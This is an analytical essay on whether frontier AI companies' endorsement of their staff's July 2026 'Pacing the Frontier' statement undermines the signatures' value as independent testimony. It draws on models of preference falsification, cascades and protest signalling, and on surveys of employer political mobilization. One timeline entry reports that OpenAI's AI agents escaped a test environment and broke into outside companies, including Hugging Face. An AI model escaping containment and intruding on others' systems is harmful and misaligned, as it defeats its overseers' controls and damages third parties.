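# Independence of employee voice when AI companies endorse their staff's risk statements

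## The July 2026 staff statement and the question it raises

*Pacing the Frontier* is a public statement about the risks of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, released it on 28 July 2026. Within a week it had more than 1,300 signatures. Most signers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies then endorsed the statement.

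People outside the industry tend to read a letter of this kind as testimony, because the signers work with systems the public has not seen and are speaking about their own employers' business. An employer's endorsement complicates that reading. An engineer who signs the same text as her chief executive may be reporting her own judgment or going along with the firm, and readers cannot tell which from her signature.

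### The request and its signers

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes its argument in two short paragraphs. The leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may want "the option to buy time". No company or country will readily slow down alone, because its competitors would not, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. In a single sentence, the signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technology and governance needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

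The signers ask for the means to slow AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow it now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this was the main reason so many people could sign, since they had to agree on preparing but not on how bad the danger is or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that a phrase as broad as "address emerging risks" lets the public picture troublesome security lapses while the signers have the end of humanity in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording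 was ambiguous on purpose and defended it.

The signers' explanations support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed while opposing any stop, and Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Signing therefore commits a person only to the view that somebody should work out how to slow down in case the world has to.

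The list on the site opens with twenty names. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, are also among them. The names from other companies include Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google; and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are not among the twenty.

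Signers could withhold their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list from 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatories, 867 by name and 267 as "Anonymous" beside an employer. Anthropic's staff made up a little under half of all signatories. Seventy people had left a comment. According to a note on the site, the comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. The note does not cover the signatures, which appear next to the employer's name and often a job title. Those affiliations give the signatures much of their weight with readers.

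Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement. Encode campaigns for AI legislation and counts among its recent successes an Illinois law requiring outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Management was therefore not the only organised interest connected to the statement.

Most of the signatures were there on the first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the evening of the release. By the next morning there were 1,224, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 on the Thursday morning, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 by 2 August.

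### What the four largest employers did

"We support this petition," Anthropic wrote, adding that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed, and that its own research from the month before pointed to the same need. The company told CNN that it was "glad to see broad agreement across the field", in a report carried by ABC11 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

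OpenAI was more guarded. It said it believed that AI development might at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The statement supports the petition's aim without mentioning the petition. Reporters at outlets including Semafor and The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) nonetheless took it as backing for the petition, which seems fair given what Altman said next.

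On 29 July, the day after the release, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) was describing the same remark as being about OpenAI researchers helping to shape the letter. The difference affects how independent the petition was. Researchers who draft a petition on their own account are speaking for themselves, but if the company's policy or communications people went over the text, employees signed something that management had already made acceptable to itself. Neither version settles which happened.

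Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond. Two weeks earlier, however, Google DeepMind's Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release.

Zuckerberg took the opposing side the same day. He said rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that controlling the technology tightly would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported. In the Wall Street Journal, he argued against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions. His quoted remarks concern rival companies and who should control AI, and do not address the petition or the Meta employees who signed it. Still, Meta's chief scientist had just signed a text that Zuckerberg plainly disliked.

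### The order of events

The sources fix the sequence fairly well from the morning of the release onwards, and poorly before that.

- **4 June.** Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios.
- **21 July.** OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) treats this incident as the letter's main catalyst.
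- **28 July, morning.** Talk spreads online of a petition among frontier staff. An early item in Business Report has employees at OpenAI and Anthropic "circulating" it.
- **28 July, afternoon.** The letter appears with more than 1,100 signatures.
- **28 July, later.** Amodei's name appears. The author of Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* had looked at the list earlier that day and not found it there. SiliconANGLE had him among the signers by 7:48 p.m. Eastern time.
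- **28 to 29 July.** Anthropic and OpenAI issue their endorsements. Anthropic's mentions the chief executive's signature and so must have come after it. Semafor reported both companies' support by 10:24 the next morning.

Nobody has published the date when the statement began circulating, though gathering a thousand names across rival companies presumably took some days. It is also unclear when the senior people agreed to sign, or whether an engineer who received the link could already see Pachocki's or Kaplan's name on it. The time a name appeared on the site is a poor guide to when that person signed, because the organisers influenced how names were displayed. For example, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided to list him under the pseudonym.

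The companies' public endorsements came too late to have produced most of the signatures. More than 1,100 were on the site when the letter came out, and about 86 percent of those counted on 2 August were there by the first evening. But staff may already have known their employers' views. Anyone at Anthropic could have read the company's call of 4 June, and Altman said in a podcast interview released the same day as the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

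### Endorsement, encouragement and coercion

Management can stand behind a staff letter in several ways, and they do different things to the people who are deciding whether to sign.

*Endorsement* is a company's public support for a statement made by its employees, aimed mainly at people outside the company. *Encouragement* is any message or act by managers that makes staff more likely to sign, without threat or reward. A research lead who posts the link in her team's chat and adds that she has signed is encouraging her team, even if she tells them to make up their own minds. *Coercion* is pressure that rests on a threat to someone's job, pay or prospects. The research lead would be coercing her team if she said she would remember who had signed when promotions came up. The threat can also be implied, for instance if she asks each team member whether they have signed yet and writes down the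 answers.

A single act can fall under two of these headings. By signing, Amodei showed both Washington and Anthropic's employees where he stood, and he may have encouraged undecided employees to sign, whether or not he meant to. Astral Codex Ten evidently had this in mind when Amodei's name appeared late. It guessed that he had waited so that nobody would think he was pressing his staff, or that the organisers had kept the letter from him until it was out. Amodei may also simply have been busy.

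The public record establishes endorsement at two companies, but there is less evidence of encouragement. No internal message asking staff to sign has been reported at Anthropic, OpenAI or anywhere else, and it is not known whether managers asked. Many employees probably knew their leaders approved, given the senior names on the list and Altman's remark about the wording, but that is far from showing that anyone pressured them. There is no sign of coercion. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers chose to be anonymous, which is some evidence against it, since an employee who signs to please a manager has little reason to hide their name.

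### Whether the statement is true, and whether the signers mean it

Much of the early criticism was about what the signers were asking for. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, saw no reason for China to hold back just because American companies did. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on whether any employees signed. Others thought large companies were using regulation to keep out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, questioned the signers' good faith, saying "They could just stop."

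The letter's supporters treated its signatures as evidence of what the signatories believed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong consensus among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". Mowshowitz wrote that, whatever one thought of the request, the letter showed unmistakably that many employees expected automated research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what would follow.

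That step needs its own defence, because the signers' sincerity doesn't settle whether the statement is true. Automated research could be as dangerous as the letter says even if all 1,324 people signed to please their managers, and they could all be sincere but mistaken. Sincerity matters because outsiders have few ways to check the statement themselves. They cannot inspect unreleased models or watch how much of a lab's research the models already do, so they rely on the word of people who can, and how much they should trust it depends partly on whose views it expresses.

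*Independence* here means the degree to which an employee would have said the same thing if management had taken no position or the opposite one. Two engineers might sign the same letter at a company whose chief executive has signed it. One has worried about automated research for years and would have signed even if the chief executive had called the letter hysterical. The other has no settled view and signs because his team lead did. Only the first engineer's signature is independent.

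Perhaps the chief executive's case convinced the second engineer, and he now sincerely believes it. Agreeing with management does not count against the first engineer either. Independence depends on what a person would have done under different management, and readers cannot tell that from a signature.

The published comments contain hints both for and against the independence of employees' views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI opened his explanation with what OpenAI had said about democratic control over the pace of AI, wrote that he strongly agreed, and then asked for more transparency about training and the internal use of models. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, pointed out that prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Either may have formed their view long before and cited company leaders to persuade readers. Gao and Carroll, by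 contrast, went well beyond OpenAI's endorsement, and it is hard to see how that would win them favor with management.

Meta is the closest example of what employees do when their chief executive is skeptical of such warnings. Sixty-two of its employees were on the first day's list, and most gave their names. Meta had not endorsed the statement, and its chief executive derided rival labs' talk of doom that same day. Some of the employees may have signed before they knew what he would say.

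## What a signature can show in theory

Readers can learn something about a signer's beliefs only if people who hold the stated view are likelier to sign than people who don't. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a particular engineer privately worries that automated research could outrun human control. The informativeness of her signature is the ratio

P(sign if worried) / P(sign if not worried)

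which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, worried and unworried people sign equally often, and the outsider should ignore the signature. If it is 10, he should multiply the odds that she is worried by ten. An endorsement by her employer can raise both probabilities, so the ratio may go up or down.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are privately worried. The signing rates that follow are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

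Suppose that without an endorsement, 10 percent of worried employees sign a statement and 1 percent of unworried employees do. Some of the worried employees stay quiet for fear of annoying management, and the few unworried signers sign because a friend asked. The company then endorses the statement. The endorsement might raise the rates to 30 percent of worried employees and 10 percent of unworried ones, because the worried feel safe and the unworried think signing will look good. Or it might only remove fear, so that 30 percent of the worried sign while the unworried stay at 1 percent.

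| | Worried who sign | Unworried who sign | Likelihood ratio | Signatures | Share of signers who are worried | Share of non-signers who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 30 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 10 | 37 | 81% | 28% |
| Endorsement draws in everyone | 90 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 3 | 160 | 56% | 25% |
| Endorsement only removes fear | 90 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 30 | 97 | 93% | 23% |

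The count rises in both cases. But each signature is much weaker evidence of worry than before if the endorsement drew in everyone, and much stronger evidence if it only removed fear. An outsider who sees only the count can't tell which happened, even from the size of the rise. If 51 percent of the worried staff signed once the fear had gone, and still only 1 percent of the others, the company would again have 160 signatures, 96 percent of them from worried people. The count depends on the share of staff who are worried and on the signing rates of worried and other staff, and the outsider knows none of the three.

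Endorsement also changes what a missing name shows. Without an endorsement, 28 percent of the non-signers are worried, against 30 percent of the whole staff, so a missing name is almost no evidence that someone is unworried. It is slightly stronger evidence after either kind of endorsement, and much stronger once signing becomes normal. If 90 percent of the worried and 60 percent of the unworried signed, 39 percent of the 690 signers would be worried but only 10 percent of the 310 non-signers. Managers at that company could infer more from a missing name than from a present one, which gives unworried people a reason to sign.

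This assumes that everybody saw the statement and that the list is complete. An employee who missed the statement because they were on holiday also counts as a non-signer. Because *Pacing the Frontier* let people sign anonymously, a manager who can't find a colleague's name on the list can't be sure that the colleague didn't sign.

### Signing to stay in good standing

The economist Timur Kuran built a model of why people might sign a statement they don't believe, or refuse to sign one they do, and later used it to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that a CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates the following spring that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that people who had come to dislike the regime hid their dislike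 as long as the opposition looked weak, which he calls preference falsification.

In his model each person has a private preference, x, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and chooses a public preference, y, to make the following sum as large as possible:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the benefit or harm to a person's reputation from being known to hold the public position y, and it grows with the number of people who publicly hold the same position. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from the person's private view x. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. Each person therefore changes sides once they expect enough others to do so, and those with the strongest private views need the fewest others to join them.

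Small changes in expectations can then have large effects. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately favours the opposition as strongly as anyone can, yet nobody says so because each expects to be alone. If people came to expect a little over 15 percent to back the opposition, more and more would join until everyone did.

People can also falsify their preferences in favour of a cause. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) used a model of open voting to show that a policy few people want in private may win strong public support. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) added that somebody may join a riot only because they think it dangerous to stay out.

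Both kinds of falsification could occur at an AI company. When management dislikes a petition, worried employees may stay quiet to protect their standing. When management endorses it, they no longer risk their standing by signing, but unworried employees may now gain by signing, depending on how much the dishonesty bothers them. Because *Pacing the Frontier* is mildly worded, an engineer who thinks the danger is remote can sign it with little dishonesty.

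Other parts of Kuran's model fit AI staff well. One more name on a list of more than a thousand hardly affects policy, while a manager's good opinion affects promotions. The statement's own page, *Pacing the Frontier*, displays a running total under the title, so potential signers could see how many people had already signed. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote there that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In the model, a bandwagon starts when people discover how many others share their view, and signatures added for that reason would be sincere.

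Two of Kuran's assumptions fit less well. He assumes that everyone ends up publicly backing one side or the other, but an employee of an AI company can just not sign, which carries little risk as long as nobody is checking who signed. He also treats private preferences as fixed, so a chief executive in his model can reward or frighten her staff but never persuade them.

### Signing because better-informed people have

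*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models persuasion. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person has a private clue that is right more than half the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

The first person follows her clue. The second can infer her clue from her choice, so he adopts if she adopted and his own clue is good, and he tosses a coin if their clues conflict. If both adopt, the third person adopts even with a bad clue, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and also adopts whatever his clue, as does everyone after him. This is called an informational cascade. Cascades tend to start early. Even with clues barely better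 than a coin toss, the chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1 percent. Cascades can also easily settle on the wrong choice. When each clue is right 75 percent of the time and adopting is the right choice, the crowd settles on adopting only 81 percent of the time, hardly better than one person choosing alone.

A prominent first mover makes the problem worse. If the person with the best evidence goes first, the second person defers to her at once, and so does everyone after. An outsider who counts a thousand adoptions then has only one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it might be better for society if the best-informed person went last, because she would trust her own evidence enough to break a mistaken cascade, but they could not easily see how that order would arise on its own.

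A chief executive or chief scientist who has seen results that most employees haven't is well placed to start a cascade by signing first. Researchers may follow because they reasonably assume that the leader knows more than they do. They are sincere and unafraid, and they would give the same answer in a secret ballot. An anonymous staff poll could therefore uncover preference falsification but would miss a cascade, even though the signatures lack independence in both cases.

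Amodei's name appeared late on the July statement, which counts against staff having signed because he did. They may still have been following other senior signers or Anthropic's call in June.

The model also assumes that people don't talk to each other, but AI researchers discuss this subject constantly. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, enough contrary evidence will eventually lead the group to change its choice. Talking helps less if everyone has read the same internal evaluation, because their evidence would not be independent, as it is in the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of research since the model, concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently or block learning altogether.

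Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A public announcement less informative than one person's clue can break a cascade, however many people have joined it. If minor reassuring news led many signers to drop their concern, that would be a reason to suspect they had been following others.

### Holding back for fear of looking biased

An honest employee may also worry about how outsiders will interpret her signature. In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris (2001) studies this kind of worry in advisers. He imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment, only so that people will listen to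 her next time. Because the policymaker knows this, he can't take the recommendation at face value even when she means it.

In the formal model, the truth is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has a private signal that is usually but not always right. A "good" adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a "bad" one wants to push the decision towards 1 whatever her signal. The decision maker hears the advice, acts, finds out the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser and later consults her again.

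Suppose a decision maker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his adviser is good. Good advisers report their signals honestly, signals are right three times in four, and bad advisers always announce 1. By Morris' formulas, announcing 0 convinces him that she is good. If she announces 1 and is wrong, his confidence that she is good falls to 20 percent. If she announces 1 and is right, it still falls, to 43 percent. A good adviser whose signal is 1 therefore has a reason to announce 0 even if she is certain that announcing 1 would prove correct. When future advice matters enough compared with the current decision, in the only equilibrium the decision maker learns nothing from what she says.

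The damage to a signer's reputation depends on which bias the listener suspects, and an employer's endorsement may change that. An official in Washington might suspect someone who signs an unendorsed statement of being a doomsayer who would raise the alarm whatever the evidence. If the company has endorsed the statement, he might instead suspect the signer of being loyal to the company or of hoping that regulation will burden smaller rivals. That gives a worried engineer who values her credibility in Washington a reason not to sign. Unlike Morris' adviser, who has only one audience, she also has to think about her managers, and she probably faces the opposite pressure at work because a manager may wonder about the people who didn't sign.

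Morris also varies his assumptions, and some of the variations suit AI staff better than the main model. If the listener thinks two opposite biases are equally likely, a good adviser can tell the truth without harming her reputation, at least when she has only two possible messages. For example, an honest engineer would have no reason to hold back from an official who thought doomsayers and loyalists were equally common. When advisers have more messages to choose from, Morris expects them to cluster in the middle. The July statement is fairly close to the middle, since it stops short of asking for a slowdown.

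He also shows that reputation can keep an adviser honest if she can later prove what she knew. Few outsiders can inspect unreleased models, so AI employees can't prove much of what they know, and his main result applies to them. More disclosure by the companies would reduce the problem.

An employee who publicly disagrees with an endorsed statement may not be sincere. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) extend Morris' analysis and find circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

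### What an official can learn from the total

Officials want to know whether the staff as a group have seen something alarming, and rarely care what one engineer believes, so they look at how many signed. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) examines when turnout can inform a leader. In the model, people hold scattered pieces of private information, and taking part is a burden to them. Some extremists take part whatever they know, to push the leader their way. Other extremists stay home, hoping the leader will decide without good information. Moderates who barely care which policy wins also stay home. Only the remaining moderates, whom Lohmann calls activist, decide whether to take part based on what they know. The leader subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder, her estimate of the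 activist moderates who took part, passes a threshold.

In Lohmann's (1995) *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as from action on either side. However, Lohmann (1994) found in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* that when people take costly action to inform voters before a ballot, they can add noise and make the decision worse.

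The subtraction is difficult to apply to AI staff. An official reading *Pacing the Frontier* would have to subtract the people who would have signed a warning about AI in any year and, at a company that endorsed it, those who sign whatever the company supports. She has no good estimate of the size of either group. In Lohmann's model, the burden of taking part keeps casual participants away, but signing is likely to be less of a burden once the chief executive has signed.

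The economist Marco Battaglini reached a bleaker result in *Public Protests and Policy Making* (2017). Like Lohmann, he started from information scattered among citizens and a policymaker who may or may not use it. He found that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, petitions and protests cannot pool it, however many citizens there are. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains why. The policymaker can't commit in advance to act on a given number of signatures, and will act only if that number convinces him. Each citizen considers what would be true if her signature were decisive.

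An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose 101 employees each have one piece of evidence about whether automated research is dangerous. Before anyone sees evidence, danger is 50 percent likely, and each piece of evidence points the right way 60 percent of the time. The employees want the government to act if danger is more likely than not, while an official wants to be at least 75 percent sure of danger before acting. If employees signed only when their own evidence was alarming, the official would need 52 signatures, because danger is 77 percent likely with 52 alarming pieces of evidence and 49 reassuring ones, but only 60 percent likely with 51 and 50.

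An engineer whose own evidence is reassuring can affect the decision only if exactly 51 of her colleagues sign. In that case there are 51 alarming pieces of evidence and 50 reassuring ones, including hers, and danger is 60 percent likely. That is enough for her to want action, so she signs despite her evidence. Everyone else with reassuring evidence reasons the same way, so the official can no longer learn anything from the total. A larger staff would not help, because the official would still require more certainty than the engineer does, and one weak piece of evidence would not make up the difference. If each piece were right 90 percent of the time, the official would act on 51 signatures. The engineer would then put the danger at 10 percent if hers were the 51st signature, so she would not sign.

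Some of this applies to the July statement. The US government never promised to act on any number of signatures, and officials may well want more proof than the signers do. AI researchers presumably know more about their field than most petitioners know about theirs, which makes the failure less likely. But probably few of them ask what would follow if their signature were the decisive one. Battaglini and colleagues also find a remedy, which they later tested in experiments. If people share their evidence in a large enough group before deciding, the group acts like one well-informed citizen, and the official can learn from them again. Researchers at an AI company can easily share evidence this way, but they may be doing so in the same chat channel where their manager posted the link to the statement.

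Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, extend Battaglini's model with a personal cost or benefit of taking part and with noise in the turnout. With these additions, the reasoning about decisive signatures matters much less. People with high costs never take part, and people with very low costs, or who enjoy it, always do. Only those in between act on their information, so only they raise turnout when there is something to worry about. Costs can therefore make a protest more credible, especially to a policymaker who leans strongly against it.

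An endorsement makes signing easier. It adds information if people who would never have signed now sign when they are worried, and removes information if people who used to decide based on their evidence now always sign. In the company of 1,000, an endorsement that makes everyone more likely to sign has both effects. Each signature is weaker evidence than before, but the total responds more to what the staff believe. If 400 employees were worried instead of 300, the count would rise by 20, compared with 9 without the endorsement. An official who knew the signing rates could use the total to estimate how many employees were worried, but without those rates might attribute the extra signatures to the endorsement.

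When officials stop trusting such petitions, they can also change how people use them. *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, by Battaglini and Bénabou, describes a low-trust equilibrium among groups that lobby independently. The groups lobby even when they have no good reason to, and the policymaker reacts only if all of them lobby. If officials in Washington came to assume that AI staff sign whatever their employer supports, they might wait for staff at every major company to speak up, and a warning from staff at only two would achieve little.

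Each signature from a company that did not endorse the statement would then be stronger evidence that the signer was worried. An unworried engineer at Meta had less to gain by signing than an unworried engineer at Anthropic, so an official should give each of the 62 Meta signatures more weight than an Anthropic one, provided the Meta signers had some idea what their chief executive thought.

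## Surveys of workers and managers about political messages from employers

Nobody has measured how often worried and unworried AI staff sign a statement once their employer supports it. The closest evidence concerns American employees whose managers talk to them about elections and legislation. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez collected most of it himself because the main national surveys of voters did not ask about employers. He studies what he calls employer mobilization, in which a company's top managers try, as company policy, to change their employees' political behaviour or attitudes.

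### How many employees hear from their managers

In April 2015 a polling firm telephoned a random national sample of 1,032 employees for Hertel-Fernandez, who summarised the results in *Office Politics*. A quarter said managers had at some point tried to engage them in politics. Hertel-Fernandez explains in *Politics at Work* that this figure combines answers to two questions. Sixteen percent said yes when asked whether top managers "make it clear which political candidates or party they prefer", and 14 percent said yes when asked whether managers or supervisors had ever contacted them about politics, for example by email, at a meeting or with a note in the pay packet.

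The 16 and 14 percent add up to 30, but only about 25 percent of employees counted as mobilized, so about 5 percent must have said yes to both questions. About 11 percent therefore counted as mobilized only because they knew whom their managers favoured, which is closer to endorsement than to encouragement. An Anthropic engineer who read that the company supported *Pacing the Frontier*, and heard nothing else about it from anyone senior, would belong in this group. The second question is also looser than Hertel-Fernandez's own definition, because it counts a supervisor who emails the team on his own initiative.

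Of 513 top corporate managers who took an online survey in December 2014 and January 2015, 46 percent said their firm had mobilized its workers, while 25 percent of workers reported such activity. The gap could arise because managers answer for the whole firm, and firms often approach only some of their staff, such as those who live in an undecided legislator's district. If a company emails 50 of its 1,000 employees, its government affairs director will report a campaign, but the other 950 employees will truthfully report no contact. Some of the 50 will also report none because they deleted the email unread.

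The 25 percent figure counts any contact, however long ago. Hertel-Fernandez's memo *Turning Americans into "Employee Voters"* cites a separate 2015 survey in which only about 5 percent of respondents had heard from their employers about politics in the previous two years. Both figures can be right if most companies send such messages only occasionally, when a bill or an election matters to them. The same survey series, however, put the share at 35 percent in the autumn of 2016. The presidential election would explain some of the rise, but the share grew sevenfold in one year, so the wording or the sample probably changed too.

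In *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace*, Hertel-Fernandez (2020) found that 49 percent of 1,212 employees surveyed in November 2019 did not know the political views of most of their senior managers, so they could hardly have been conforming to those views. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew much more about their leaders' views on AI risk, since both chief executives talk about it in public.

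### What employees did in response

Among employees who had heard from their managers in the 2015 survey, 47 percent said the messages had changed something they did or thought. This was a low bar, because interviewers asked only whether the information had made people "more likely to" do various things. The most common answers were turning out to vote (32 percent) and registering to vote (24 percent). Fifteen percent said they had become more likely to vote for a candidate the employer favoured, and the same share said they had become more likely to contact a legislator about a policy. Contacting a legislator is the closest of these to signing a petition to the government, and those who gave that answer make up about 4 percent of all employees.

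Self-reports like these can overstate or understate the effect of an employer's message. An employee who would have voted anyway may credit the company's reminder, while one who gradually adopted management's view of a tax bill may believe he always held it. Memory also skews the answers, because people are more likely to remember messages about issues that were in the news. Hertel-Fernandez accepts that such answers are not direct evidence that the messages had an effect.

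The poorest quarter of contacted workers were about twice as likely as the richest quarter to say they had changed their vote or their position on an issue, but no more likely to agree with their employer's messages. Hertel-Fernandez suspects that some were following management to protect their jobs, though he says he cannot tell from the survey. He may well be right about some of them, but votes are secret and these workers were describing their opinions to a pollster rather than to their boss, so at least part of the change was probably sincere.

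The richest quarter of respondents were nearly two and a half times as likely as the poorest quarter to say an employer's message had made them contact a legislator. Only 249 people gave enough information for this comparison, or about 60 in each income group, so the ratio is uncertain. It is still a reason not to assume that well-paid employees ignore what management wants. If they respond by lobbying legislators, that is similar to signing a petition.

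The best evidence that employers can change what people believe comes from a poll about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In December 2011 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research organisation, asked 1,212 adults where they had got their information about the law. Hertel-Fernandez compared those who named their employer as a source with those who did not, allowing for party, ideology, income and their other sources. Of those who relied on their employer, 17 percent expected to be better off under the law, against 26 percent of the others. The interviewers also put arguments for compulsory insurance to people who opposed it. Nearly half of the opponents who had not relied on an employer changed their minds, compared with about 34 percent of those who had.

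No manager was listening to these interviews, so fear probably doesn't explain the difference. Either employers had persuaded people, or people who already disliked the law had paid more attention to employers who agreed with them. Hertel-Fernandez also checked whether employers were just passing on technical facts about company health plans. If they were, employees insured through work should have heard more from their employers and changed their minds more than other employees. Neither was true, so he concluded that employers had mostly been giving their political opinion.

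Legislators' offices seem to take letters from employees seriously. In the autumn of 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and two colleagues asked 101 senior congressional staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and varied at random who had written them. Of the staffers who read that the writers worked for a large local company, 62 percent thought the letters at least somewhat representative of opinion in the constituency. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a citizens' group. Hertel-Fernandez takes this as evidence of the power of letters that employers organise, but the description did not mention that the employer had organised anything. The experiment therefore leaves open how far staffers would discount the letters if they knew management had asked for them.

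The groups were small, with 29 staffers in the employee condition. Most of the difference came from places with high unemployment, where 72 percent thought the employees' letters were representative, compared with 22 percent for the other letters. Elsewhere the figures were 45 and 38 percent. Staffers apparently read the employees' letters as a warning about local jobs, which a petition from AI researchers would not be.

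### Warnings, discomfort and retaliation

In *Politics at Work*, Hertel-Fernandez reports from a 2015 survey that 20 percent of workers contacted by their employers had heard a manager mention cutting hours, cutting jobs or closing sites because of politics. His 2015 article for The American Prospect used the same survey but put the share who had experienced pressure at 28 percent. The higher figure also includes workers whom the contact had made uncomfortable, even if no manager had mentioned cuts or closures.

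The book reports that 15 percent of contacted workers felt uncomfortable. Out of every 100 contacted workers, 20 heard a warning, 15 were uncomfortable, and 28 were in at least one of these groups, so 7 must have been in both. About a third of those who heard a warning were therefore uncomfortable (7 of 20), compared with a tenth of the rest (8 of 80). This fits Hertel-Fernandez's statement that warnings made discomfort three times as likely. The other 13 of the 20 who heard a warning did not say it had made them uncomfortable.

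The 28 percent comes to 7 percent of all employees, with a margin of error from 3 to 10 percent, or 4 to 14 million people, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*. Hertel-Fernandez calls this contact coercive, but much of it would not count as the kind of coercion that matters for a petition. In 2012, for example, the paper manufacturer Georgia-Pacific told its employees that many of them might "suffer the consequences" if the wrong candidates won. That warning was about the election result, so an employee who voted the other way faced the same risk as everyone else, and nobody would have known how she voted. A manager who threatens to hold a missing signature against an employee is threatening her for her own decision.

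Hertel-Fernandez argues that the honesty of such warnings matters little, because employees know the employer has the power to act on them. This is a fair point about how the warnings feel, but employees can also learn from an honest warning. A wind power company may be right when it tells its staff that their jobs depend on a tax credit that is about to expire, and an employee who then writes to Congress may be acting on her own judgment.

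In the 2016 survey, 16 percent of the 459 employees asked said that someone at their workplace had been fired, passed over for promotion or treated unfairly partly because of their politics. This figure doesn't measure how many employees suffer retaliation, since hundreds of people at a large company could report the same firing, some of them on the basis of rumour. The 28 percent often quoted as the share who feared losing a promotion over their views includes people who answered "don't know".

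Thirty-nine percent said a manager had discovered whether they voted, whom they supported or something else about their politics. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that for many Americans the ballot is not secret at work. But the question did not cover how the manager found out, so the figure may include employees who shared their views voluntarily, such as by talking about the election over lunch.

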